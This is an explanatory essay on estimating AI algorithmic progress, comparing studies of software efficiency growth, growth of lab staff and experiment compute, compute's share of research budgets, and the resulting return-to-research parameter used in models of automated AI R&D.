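Ho estimates that software efficiency across all training, including post-training, rises about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2- to 50-fold. This is an informed guess, and he says it might change from one day to the next. One of his checks suggests a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same amount of training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which corresponds to a 2- to 5-fold gain a year.

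There is even less evidence on post-training alone. Anthropic has published an informal estimate of 3 times a year without explaining it. Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that the first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on tests of hard science and mathematics questions, such as GPQA and MATH. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* compares the size of this gain, on some benchmarks, to that of the gain from the transformer.

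If algorithms improved tenfold every year, they would have improved about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho points out that the two models' designs do not look different enough to explain such a gain. He finds much of the explanation in researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most of the progress came from data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter the text heavily, adjust the mixture, and add synthetic examples aimed at the tasks they care about.

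Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance and needed only 3 percent of the compute used to train the teacher. Analysts usually count only the small model's compute, so DistilBERT appears to be more than thirty times as efficient. But someone had to train the teacher first, so distillation helps companies that are catching up much more than it helps the leader. Distillation also can't explain all of the measured progress, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

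Better data raises A, but the law of motion has no separate input for it. According to Ho, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and training environments. If this spending produces a large part of the measured g_A, the law overstates how much researchers and experiments contribute.

The table puts the estimates on the same scale. Where a study reports a range of doubling times, the last column converts it to yearly factors.

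| Estimate | Models and period | What it covers | g_A | Yearly factor | Doubling time | Range of yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Vision, 2012–2019 | Training to AlexNet's accuracy | 0.52 | 1.7× | 16 months | None given |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | Vision, from 2012 | Training, fitted equation | 0.93 | 2.5× | 9 months | 1.4–10× (95%) |
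| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language, 2012–2023 | Pretraining | 0.99 | 2.7× | 8.4 months | 1.8–5.3× (95%), later 1.5–64× |
| Cunningham and colleagues, GPT-2's loss | Language, 2019–2026 | Pretraining | 0.94 | 2.5× | 8.9 months | None given |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Language, to 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 1.79 | 6× | 4.6 months | 2–50× (95%) |
| The same, simpler regression | Language, to 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3.00 | 20× | 2.8 months | 7–40× (95%) |
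| Scher's overall guess | Language, to 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3.00 | 20× | 2.8 months | 2–200× (80%) |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | Language, early 2026 | All training, including data | 2.30 | 10× | 3.6 months | 2–50× (80%) |

Whitfill and colleagues estimate from the length of the tasks that models can complete that software efficiency has risen by a factor of 3.5 a year. This rate falls between the pretraining figures and the later ones.

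The price of using a model has fallen even faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the price of reaching a fixed capability drops 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Some of that drop comes from better hardware, and A does not include the cost of running a model after training, so these figures are not directly comparable with growth in A.

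### Gains that grow with the training run

Each of these estimates gives a single rate for training runs of every size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained small networks, with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to test how far that is justified.

The researchers first removed or replaced modern components one at a time. Most of these changes affected efficiency by less than a factor of two each. The gains also overlapped, so the combined changes improved efficiency only 7.9 times, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate results. The researchers estimate that the innovations they did not test add less than another factor of ten, which would put the total gain at small scale from 2012 to 2023 below 100 times. *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies a gain of about 22,000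 times over the same period.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM, at several sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one that took more compute. By contrast, a transformer with 2017 components and one with current components improved at almost the same rate as they grew, so the later improvements help small and large runs about equally.

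Extrapolating to 2023 training runs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain comes from the switch to the transformer and the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule of training on more text for a given network size.

Cunningham and colleagues summarise these results as efficiency gains of about 2.5 times a year at frontier scale and 1.5 at small scale, or growth rates of 0.92 and 0.41. The small-scale figure is closer to a ceiling than a central estimate, since even a hundredfold gain over eleven years works out to only 1.5 times a year. At frontier scale, a 3,360-fold gain over the same years works out to 2.1 times a year, a little below their figure of 2.5.

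This affects what the model of research has to explain. After the transformer was invented, its advantage over the LSTM kept growing because developers trained bigger models. Ho's Epoch AI essay reports that in the experiments, this advantage rose from 6.3 times at 10^15 operations to 26 times at 3 × 10^16, about a fourfold rise from a thirtyfold increase in compute. The compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year. If the same relation held at much larger scales, the transformer alone, invented in 2017, would have raised measured efficiency about 1.8 times a year. Dividing the frontier rate of 2.5 by 1.8 leaves 1.4 times a year for all other discoveries, close to the small-scale figure.

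On this reading, research effort has to explain a growth rate of only 0.3 to 0.4, and larger training runs produced the rest. But the exact split is very uncertain, because the calculation extrapolates a pattern from tiny networks across more than six orders of magnitude. Ho calls Gundlach and colleagues' own extrapolation heroic for the same reason. The direction of the correction is easier to defend, since Chan and colleagues point out more generally that software and compute grew together, so estimates from these years may credit software with gains that rising compute made possible.

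The measured rate also depends on the baseline model. As training runs grow, transformers seem to become more efficient every year compared with an LSTM, but the same sequence of models may show hardly any progress compared with an early transformer.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either A or training compute, whichever is smaller. Once A exceeds training compute, better algorithms don't help until developers do larger training runs. They also suggest, more hopefully, that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because their employers were planning large runs. With a fixed supply of compute, researchers might have looked for methods that work well at small scale, and perhaps found them.

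The GPT-2 figure is hard to reconcile with slow progress at small scale. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs did not contribute to the 700-fold gain since 2019. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at small scale from 2012 to 2023 at less than a hundredfold, even including that switch. GPT-2 was larger than their test networks, and the 700-fold figure extends three years past 2023. Faster hardware and better training text may also account for some of the difference. Even so, a gap this large suggests either that their list misses important improvements or that the GPT-2 figure measures more than algorithms.

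### Has the rate risen since 2024?

The older studies cannot show whether the rate of progress changed over time, because their equations assume a constant rate. Erdil and Besiroglu considered estimating a separate level of efficiency for each year but had too few models to do it. They warn against concluding from their result that the rate was constant.

Some other software has improved steadily for decades. Hernandez and Brown report that programs for mixed-integer programming, a class of planning problems, doubled in speed about every 13 months for 21 years. That record comes from the head of a company that sells such programs, and averaging over 1,892 problems hides some of the jumps in speed.

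Estimates of efficiency growth rose from about 3x a year before 2023 to between 6x and 20x in more recent work, but the same underlying rate could have produced both sets of results. The newer studies' ranges overlap almost completely with the revised range for the older estimate. The newer studies also use different tests and include some post-training.

Trends in capability give a better reason to suspect a speed-up. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. Chan and colleagues report that this length used to double about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Ho observes that capabilities improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. Epoch AI adds that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a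 smaller model. If capability rises faster and training compute does not, the residual method gives a higher growth rate for A.

The conclusion depends on the compute figures, which have become less reliable. Cunningham and colleagues describe estimates for models since 2024 as uncertain, and post-training makes up a growing part of training compute that developers mostly don't publish. Reasoning models also use extra compute when they answer, which training compute does not include. Leaving out either kind of compute would make algorithms seem to improve faster than they do.

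A single large advance can also look like a lasting increase in the growth rate. Suppose efficiency kept rising 3 times a year and reasoning models added one tenfold gain over two years. Efficiency would then rise an average of about 9.5 times a year over those two years, almost exactly Ho's figure for all training. The rate would then return to 3 times a year unless developers found another advance as large. With only a few years of data, nobody can distinguish a one-time gain from a lasting change in the rate.

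The GPT-2 figure makes a dramatic acceleration in pretraining unlikely. If efficiency at that level had risen tenfold a year in the last two of the seven years, those two years would account for a hundredfold gain. Efficiency would then have risen only sevenfold over the first five years, or by a factor of about 1.5 a year, which is well below most estimates for that period. So if progress has sped up to anything like tenfold a year, the speedup is more likely to have come from post-training and data aimed at particular skills.

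Ho says only that a recent acceleration is possible. Cunningham and colleagues describe the historical rate as smooth and steady, and use a tripling each year in their calculations. They ask AI companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, which would settle whether progress has accelerated.

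## How fast have researchers and experiment compute grown?

The steady-state formula compares growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort, g_R, which is at least as hard to measure. Some researchers count the papers a field publishes each year, while others add up the staff and computing budgets of a few leading companies. The two methods cover different people, and only the second includes compute.

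### Counting papers

Ho and Whitfill counted papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language modelling, using the subject labels in OpenAlex, a public index of research. Following earlier work, they used the number of papers as R. Unlike a headcount, a paper count partly accounts for skill, because productive researchers publish more.

Deciding which papers to count is hard. The transformer relies on residual connections, which let information bypass some of a network's layers, an idea that draws heavily on computer vision research. Counting only language papers would omit this work, but adding all vision papers would include many that never helped a language model. Counting authors instead of papers has the same problem and doesn't account for productivity.

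A paper count also leaves out experiment compute, so R stays the same if a laboratory writes the same number of papers with ten times as many chips. A company that keeps its methods secret adds nothing to the count. The choice of method affects the conclusion, since Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the return to research are above 1 with paper counts and just below 1 with company data.

### Staff at the leading companies

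Estimates of annual staff growth range from 1.6 to 3 times. Ho and Whitfill use 2.3 times a year (a continuous growth rate of 0.85), based on counts of OpenAI's staff after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Whitfill and colleagues use 1.6 times a year (0.47) for the same company, even though Parker Whitfill is an author of both papers. Over three years, the higher rate multiplies the staff by 13 and the lower by four. The two counts may cover different years, which could explain part of the gap.

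For *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on headcounts, pay and compute at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite this work for growth of two to three times a year at OpenAI and Anthropic from 2022 to 2024. They give the same range for total staff at frontier labs from 2023 to 2025, based on Epoch AI's data.

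The disagreement about staff growth changes g_R relatively little, because labour has a smaller exponent than compute. If compute grows at a log rate of 1.3 a year and s is 0.67, g_R is 1.03 when staff grows by a factor of 1.6 a year and 1.23 when it grows by a factor of 3.

All of these figures count employees, many of whom do no research. If a company grows from 1,000 employees, 500 of them researchers, to 2,300 employees, 900 of them researchers, its staff has grown 2.3 times but its research staff only 1.8 times. Whitfill and Wu's headcounts do not separate researchers and engineers from operations and product staff, so their growth rates are right for L only if researchers and engineers stayed the same share of staff. That seems doubtful for companies that began selling products on a large scale during these years. The counts also give a new graduate and a veteran equal weight.

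### Compute at the companies and in the world

Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's annual spending to estimate that compute grew at a rate of 1.3 a year, or 3.7 times a year. Whitfill and colleagues built a longer series for OpenAI's research and development compute, from 2018 to 2025, using OpenAI's nonprofit tax filings and Epoch AI's data on later spending. To convert dollars into arithmetic operations, they had to guess which chips OpenAI used, how busy it kept them and what it paid.

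The result is close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart. It has nearly the same slope as METR's measure of task length, which doubled about every seven months in those years, so OpenAI's research and development compute must have grown about 3.3-fold a year, a continuous rate of about 1.2 a year.

The world's AI chip capacity has grown at the same pace, 3.3 times a year, according to a 2026 Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. This total includes chips that serve customers, so it tracks experiment compute only if the share used for experiments stays roughly constant. The total still limits how fast the industry's experiment compute can grow, though one company can outpace it by taking a larger share of the chips.

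More recent company figures show no slowdown. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic disclosed its costs in October 2026, when it filed to go public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the filing that Anthropic spent at least $1.20 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025, and at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. Its total compute bill rose proportionally less, from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion.

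| Quantity | Period | Yearly factor | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff (Ho and Whitfill) | From late 2022 | 2.3× | 0.85 |
| OpenAI staff (Whitfill and colleagues) | To 2025 | 1.6× | 0.47 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic staff (Whitfill and Wu) | 2022–2024 | 2–3× | 0.69–1.10 |
| Frontier laboratories' staff (cited by Cunningham and colleagues) | 2023–2025 | 2–3× | 0.69–1.10 |
| OpenAI compute, from spending (Ho and Whitfill) | From late 2022 | 3.7× | 1.30 |
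| OpenAI research and development compute, in operations (Whitfill and colleagues) | 2018–2025 | about 3.3× | about 1.2 |
| World AI chip capacity (cited by Cunningham and colleagues) | Published 2026 | 3.3× | 1.19 |
| OpenAI total compute spending, planned (Epoch AI) | 2025–2026 | about 3× | 1.10 |
| Anthropic spending on training, research and internal compute (Tom's Hardware) | First half 2025 to first half 2026 | 4.9× | 1.60 |

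Some rows measure dollars and others measure computation. A dollar buys more computation each year, so growth in spending understates growth in E. As an illustration, if the price of computation fell by a quarter each year, spending growth of 1.3 would mean that computation grew at about 1.6. Ho and Whitfill's figure may therefore be too low, although the longer series, measured in operations, shows no sign of this.

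Cunningham and colleagues round the growth of both staff and chips to a tripling each year, which for staff is the top of the published range. Research effort then also triples each year, whatever the compute share, because a weighted average of two equal growth rates is that same rate.

### How much of it goes to experiments?

The estimate that final training runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute starts from press reports on the company's finances. OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on serving users. It also booked $1 billion for research compute, as part of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion for research and $5 billion for training and research together.

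Epoch AI then estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million on the final training runs of the models it released or announced from spring 2024 to spring 2025. For GPT-4.5, probably the most expensive of these, Epoch AI estimated that 40,000 to 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Even at the top of all three ranges, that run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute.

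The $5 billion figure is uncertain. It comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection, and Epoch AI has cautioned that the meaning of the separate training and research lines is unclear. The other 90 percent is an upper limit on experiment compute, because some of it paid for synthetic training data and other development work.

The pattern holds at two smaller companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses their prospectuses to show that final runs took 22.6 percent of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. Experiments' share of the actual operations is smaller than their share of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than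 during a final run.

Experiment compute grows at a different rate from total research and development compute only when experiments' share of the total changes. If that share rose from half at OpenAI in 2018 to 90 percent in 2025, experiment compute grew only 0.08 a year faster than the total, and the share now has little room to rise further. Growth in total research and development compute is therefore a reasonable stand-in for growth in E.

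Whitfill and Wu assume that laboratories use a third as much compute for research as for final training runs, based on a reported ratio of research to training spending at OpenAI. Epoch AI's estimate implies that OpenAI used up to nine times as much compute for research as for final training runs, a ratio up to 27 times higher. If the ratio is constant, its level doesn't affect growth rates, but it greatly affects estimates of s.

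### Estimating s from a research budget

In the earlier example of a well-balanced research budget, s equalled compute's share of spending. To derive this in general, let w be the yearly cost of a researcher and p the price of a unit of computation. The company wants to reach a given research effort, R = L^(1−s) · E^s, at the lowest total cost, wL + pE.

At the cheapest mix, one more unit of research effort costs the same amount, μ, whether the company buys it with researchers or with compute. If one were cheaper, the company could save money by shifting its budget. An extra researcher adds (1−s) · R/L to research effort, and an extra unit of compute adds s · R/E. Each must cost what its contribution is worth:

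w = μ · (1−s) · R/L

p = μ · s · R/E

Multiplying the first line by L and the second by E gives the two parts of the budget:

wL = μ · (1−s) · R

pE = μ · s · R

The whole budget is μ · R, so compute's share of it is exactly s. Cunningham and colleagues prove a more general version for any formula in which doubling both inputs doubles R. In that version, compute's share of spending equals the percentage increase in R from a 1 percent rise in compute at the company's current mix of inputs, and this share can change as the mix changes.

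Ho and Whitfill applied this to OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had $700 million in salaries and $1 billion in research compute, and got a compute share of 1/1.7, or 59 percent. When they counted only research staff, added stock compensation and included a broader set of research costs, they got about 75 percent. Their central value of 0.67 is the average of the two shares.

The range could easily be wider. Whitfill and Wu assume that salaries are 40 percent of total pay at AI companies, so $700 million in salaries would mean $1.75 billion in total pay. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on everything except final runs, according to Epoch AI's figures. Combining these numbers gives four possible values of s for the same company in the same year.

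| Compute counted | Staff cost counted | Compute share |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, booked as research | $0.7 billion, salaries | 59% |
| $1 billion, booked as research | $1.75 billion, total pay | 36% |
| $4.5 billion, all but final runs | $0.7 billion, salaries | 87% |
| $4.5 billion, all but final runs | $1.75 billion, total pay | 72% |

The last row comes closest to the definitions of E and L. It still includes staff who do no research, and excluding them would raise the share. But some of the $4.5 billion paid for things other than experiments.

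Accounts from other companies point to a similar share for compute. Epoch AI took its figures from the prospectuses of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax spent $142 million on research and development compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, so compute made up 75 percent of the combined spending. Z.ai spent $183 million on compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of the year, a compute share of 72 percent. Subtracting Denain and Wu's estimates for final runs lowers both shares to about 70 percent. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate by Cottier and colleagues (2024) that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models.

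A value around 0.7 is therefore reasonable. With Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for labour and compute, g_R stays between 1.01 and 1.24 even at the extremes of 0.36 and 0.87.

### When the cost-share argument fails

The argument assumes that a company can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price. Anthropic's filing describes a "compute-constrained environment" in which customers want more computing than the company has. Suppose compute takes two thirds of a research budget, and an extra dollar of compute would add twice as much research as an extra dollar of staff, but the company cannot get more chips. The ratio of compute's exponent to staff's is then 4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, so s is 0.8, which is higher than compute's two-thirds share of spending.

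A shortage of researchers has the opposite effect. If hiring one more expert forces a company to raise the pay of its existing experts, the hire costs more than one salary, so labour's exponent is larger than its share of spending.

Timing is also a problem because Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, so its budget this year partly reflects a forecast from last year or earlier. Pay in shares is also hard to value when a company's worth is rising quickly, since using the share price on the grant date can give a much lower labour cost than using today's price.

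Ho and Whitfill's growth rates are also hard to reconcile with a constant s. If compute spending grows at 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85, compute's share of the budget can stay at 67 percent only if pay per person rises by 57 percent every year. With constant pay, the share would rise to 83 percent in two years. A lasting drift like this could mean that research effort is not a Cobb-Douglas function of labour and compute. The formula for g_R still works in that case if it weights each year's growth rates by that year's spending shares.

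### Growth in spending minus growth in prices

Cunningham and colleagues describe a way to calculate research effort without counting people or chips. A research budget grows because the company buys more inputs or because the inputs become more expensive. The growth rate of the budget is the sum of the two effects, so

g_R = g_spending − g_prices

g_prices is the average growth rate of input prices, weighted by each input's share of spending. Suppose compute accounts for two thirds of spending and its price falls at 0.29 a year, while pay per researcher rises at 0.10 a year. Then g_prices is -0.16 a year, and if spending grows at 1.3 a year, research effort grows at 1.46 a year.

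Nobody publishes a suitable price index for this formula. Compute prices fall quickly and wages do not, so a general inflation rate would be badly wrong. When Cunningham and colleagues wrote in September 2026, they also had no record of any laboratory's research spending over time.

Anthropic's filing a month later partly filled that gap. The company's research and development costs rose about fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, a growth rate of 1.6. If input prices did not change on average, research effort grew at the same rate, well above the 1.15 that Ho and Whitfill's figures give for OpenAI. The rate for research effort would be higher if computation became cheaper and lower if pay rose. The costs include final training runs and internal use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the comparison spans one year at a company that was growing unusually fast.

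### Whose research counts?

OpenAI's algorithms improve partly because of research done elsewhere, such as residual connections. Ho and Whitfill argue that the number of researchers and the supply of compute have probably both grown more slowly in universities than in companies. If so, company data overstate the growth of the total effort to improve algorithms, which makes the return to research look too low.

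To illustrate the size of this effect, suppose companies did a fifth of the useful research in 2022 and universities did the rest. Company effort grows at 1.15 a year and university effort at 0.2. Total effort grows at 0.39 at first, but three years later companies do about four fifths of the work and the total grows at 0.97. The average over the three years is 0.68, little more than half the rate in the company data. The growth rate also rises over this period, whereas the steady-state formula assumes it is constant.

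The correction may be smaller than this. Ho and Whitfill note that outside ideas may be much less useful to the leading companies, because nobody knows in advance whether they will work in very large training runs. Using OpenAI alone can also introduce the opposite error, because when new laboratories join the field, total company effort grows faster than effort at the older ones. Whitfill and Wu's data, for example, begin in 2022 for Anthropic and in 2023 for DeepSeek. However, some of the newcomers' work repeats what others have done in secret.

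Laboratories also learn from each other. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can copy what works. MiniMax partly fits this expectation. According to Anthropic, it collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its models. But over three quarters of its research and development spending on compute still went to something other than final training runs, and Z.ai's proportions were close to OpenAI's. Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, partly because a company needs months to train a new model even after it knows what to copy. A laboratory's own experiments therefore seem to matter considerably, which supports using company data despite the spillovers.

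### AI systems as research workers

Neither method includes K, the compute that companies spend on AI systems that do research. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems contributed no research labour before 2025, although they consider 2024 a borderline case. The omission is probably harmless for the years that most of the growth figures cover.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it stated that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (AI models writing code for its own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. That share therefore doubled about every four weeks. If OpenAI's total research compute kept growing 3.7-fold a year, the amount used for internal coding inference, K, grew about 190-fold over the same six months.

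The effect on research effort depends on how large the share is, which OpenAI did not disclose. A share that has grown 100-fold cannot have started above 1 percent. With the other inputs unchanged, a hundredfold rise in K raises research effort by 0.5 percent if K's exponent in R is 0.001, and by 58 percent if it is 0.1. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will use 5 to 10 percent of its compute to run research AIs and 35 percent for their experiments.

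Cunningham and colleagues infer that research effort is now growing much faster than before, based on OpenAI's statement. They leave K out of their calculation because no company publishes its spending on it and its share is probably still low. The spending formula is another reason to be cautious about their inference. Every chip that OpenAI moved from experiments to coding models raised K but lowered E. If the company had balanced its budget well, moving a little compute between the two would have left research effort about the same.

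Research effort rises if better models let the same compute do more research than it did six months earlier. In the spending formula, this is a fall in the price of AI research labour, possibly a steep one. Measuring the fall would require knowing how much more research a better model does with the same compute, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no evidence on this.

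## Which parameter values reproduce the observed rates?

Nobody can observe the return to research directly. Researchers calculate it by turning the steady-state formula round:

r = g_A / [(1−s) · g_L + s · g_E]

The parameter r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In company data, research labour grows at a rate of about 0.85 a year and experiment compute at 1.30. A common estimate for efficiency is 1.10, which means it triples each year. These figures leave one equation with two unknowns, r and the compute share s.

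### A curve of possible values

If compute contributes little to research, effort has grown only about as fast as the staff, so each doubling of effort must have produced a lot of progress. If compute contributes a great deal, effort has grown faster and each doubling has produced less. With the growth rates above, the possible pairs lie on the curve

r = 1.10 / (0.85 + 0.45 · s)

The table's column for a tripling gives four points on this curve. The other two columns show the same calculation for the slower progress measured in small training runs and for the tenfold yearly gain that some recent estimates suggest.

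| Compute share (s) | Growth of research effort | r if A grows 1.5× a year | r if A grows 3× a year | r if A grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 1.29 | 2.71 |
| 0.4 | 1.03 | 0.39 | 1.07 | 2.24 |
| 0.67 | 1.15 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.77 |

All four pairs in a column reproduce the same history exactly, but they imply very different rates of progress once the inputs stop growing together. If companies stop hiring while experiment compute keeps growing, progress continues at the old rate when s is 1 but gradually slows toward zero when s is 0.

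An r from one fit therefore can't be combined with an s from another. For example, combining the r of 1.29 from the first row with the s of 1 from the last predicts that efficiency grows 5.4-fold a year, although both values were fitted to a threefold yearly increase.

The curve is fairly flat because labour and compute have grown at similar rates. For any s, r must lie between g_A/g_E and g_A/g_L, which here means between 0.85 and 1.29. If the two inputs had grown at exactly the same rate, every s would give the same r, and we could not infer anything about s from the historical rates.

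Small changes in the data can still affect whether r is above or below 1, an important threshold in models of automated research. If efficiency tripled each year, r would be below 1 when s is above 0.56. If it grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, the central estimate for language models before rounding, r would be below 1 when s is above 0.31. Rounding therefore changes the cutoff for s by 0.25, which is more than most arguments about s would change the estimate of s itself.

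A second period with a different mix of inputs would, in principle, determine both s and r. Suppose research staff grew at 1.10 and compute at only 0.50 for a few years, and efficiency growth settled at 0.67. Those years would give a second curve, which would cross the first only near an s of 0.67 and an r of 0.96. An s of 0.4 would be ruled out, because it would require an r of 1.07 in the first period and 0.78 in the second. AI has not had such a period yet, since staff and compute have both grown quickly throughout.

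### Why λ and β stay unknown

Average growth rates cannot separate λ from β, and Erdil and colleagues show that even a long record can add little. If the logarithms of A and research effort have correlation ρ, then n observations are only as informative about each exponent as n(1−ρ²) observations would be if the two were uncorrelated.

For the American economy between 1948 and 2014, the correlation between productivity and the number of researchers is 0.974, so the 67 yearly observations provide about as much information for separating β from λ as three would if the two variables were uncorrelated. Erdil and colleagues estimate β at 5.4 with a standard error of 2.5, and λ at 1.3 with a standard error of 0.8. Their estimate of the ratio λ/β is much more precise, about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, provided that λ is positive.

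There is even less data for AI. The law of motion has three parameters (θ, λ and β), so fitting it without further assumptions requires at least four measurements of A at different times. Most studies of AI algorithms publish only one average growth rate, which is equivalent to two measurements.

### Fits for language models

Ho and Whitfill get their r of 0.955 from the growth rates above and an s of 0.67. In a rougher calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so r is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1 regardless of the compute share.

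The two results are close but hardly independent, because both take a tripling of efficiency from the same line of research on language models. If that number is wrong, both values of r are wrong by the same proportion. Cunningham and colleagues also list two higher estimates for all of training, 3.5 times and 10 times a year. With their own figure for input growth, these estimates would give r values of 1.14 and 2.10.

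Both fits also combine data from different periods. The tripling comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, while most of the figures for staff and spending start in 2022 or later. If research effort grew more slowly in the earlier years, the true r for that period is higher. For instance, if effort grew at 0.7 a year, a yearly tripling of efficiency gives an r of 1.57.

Cunningham and colleagues address one part of this problem by leaving out the recent surge in compute for AI systems that do research. They do this partly because their efficiency estimate dates from 2024, before most of that spending. Dividing the old rate of progress by the new growth in effort would make r look too low.

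A smaller compute share and slower growth in labour lead to a considerably higher r. One way to arrive at a smaller share is to ask how much researchers would slow down with a tenth of their compute, once they had adapted. If they would work 2.5 times more slowly, s is 0.4, because 10^0.4 is 2.5. (The share of 0.67 would mean that they work 4.7 times more slowly.) Suppose also that compute grows fourfold a year, efficiency 3.5-fold, and labour only 1.6-fold. Then

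g_R = 0.6 × 0.47 + 0.4 × 1.39 = 0.84

r = 1.25 / 0.84 = 1.50

The correct r depends on where the 1.6 comes from. It could come from a workforce that doubles each year, with 2 raised to the power of 0.7 to allow for people duplicating each other's work. But λ already accounts for duplication, so discounting labour beforehand moves part of λ out of r, and the result is no longer comparable with the other values of r. If labour doubles each year and isn't discounted, the same calculation gives 1.29. The 1.6 could also be plain headcount growth, since Whitfill and colleagues use that rate for OpenAI's staff, and then 1.50 is correct for those inputs.

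Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from a doubling time of six months, a compromise between two estimates. Forethought considers the usual estimate of eight months conservative because it excludes post-training. The other estimate comes from an informal analysis in which the amount of text a model handles per dollar doubled every 3.6 months. Forethought considers that rate too fast because it includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

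A six-month doubling time means efficiency grows fourfold a year, or at a rate of 1.39. With Ho and Whitfill's inputs, this gives an r of 1.20. But Forethought measures research effort by the number of human researchers alone, which amounts to setting s to 0. With research labour growing at 0.85 a year, r would be 1.63. More than half of the gap between 0.96 and 1.63 comes from leaving out compute, and the rest from the faster rate of progress.

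| Inputs | g_A | g_L | g_E | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, company data | 1.10 | 0.85 | 1.30 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | any | 1.00 |
| Forethought's rate of progress, Ho and Whitfill's inputs | 1.39 | 0.85 | 1.30 | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| Low compute share, labour doubling | 1.25 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.40 | 1.29 |
| Low compute share, labour growing 1.6× | 1.25 | 0.47 | 1.39 | 0.40 | 1.50 |
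| Forethought's rate of progress, labour only | 1.39 | 0.85 | – | 0 | 1.63 |

### Vision and reinforcement learning

Erdil and colleagues measure research effort in computer vision and reinforcement learning by the number of people who published papers on each subject. In vision, software efficiency doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Dividing its growth rate by the growth rate of the number of authors gives an r of 1.45, which implies that the number of authors grew at about 0.64 a year, nearly doubling each year.

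This division is correct only in a steady state (or if λ is very large) and gives no margin of error, so they go on to use Bayesian inference. This method starts with a range of plausible parameter values, called the prior, and narrows it using the data.

They first add random noise to the law of motion, so the same effort can produce more progress in one year than in another. Their prior for λ and β allows only positive values and gives each parameter an even chance of being above or below 1, and a 90 percent chance of lying between 0.08 and 12.7. The resulting prior for r is wide, with a median of 1 and a 90 percent range from 0.027 to 37.5.

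A computer then tries many combinations of parameters and gives more weight to those that make the observed progress likely. Efficiency in vision doubled about 13 times in ten years, a total gain of roughly 10,000-fold. If λ is 1 and β is 0.7, growth of 0.64 a year in the number of authors would produce a steady-state gain of about 9,000-fold over the decade, close to the observed gain. If β is 2 instead, the gain would be only 24-fold. That combination could produce the observed gain only with extraordinary luck or a very fast start, so it gets much less weight.

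| Field | Efficiency doubling time | r by simple division | Median r | Middle 50% | Middle 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 1.24–1.60 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 1.10–2.01 | 0.46–3.67 |

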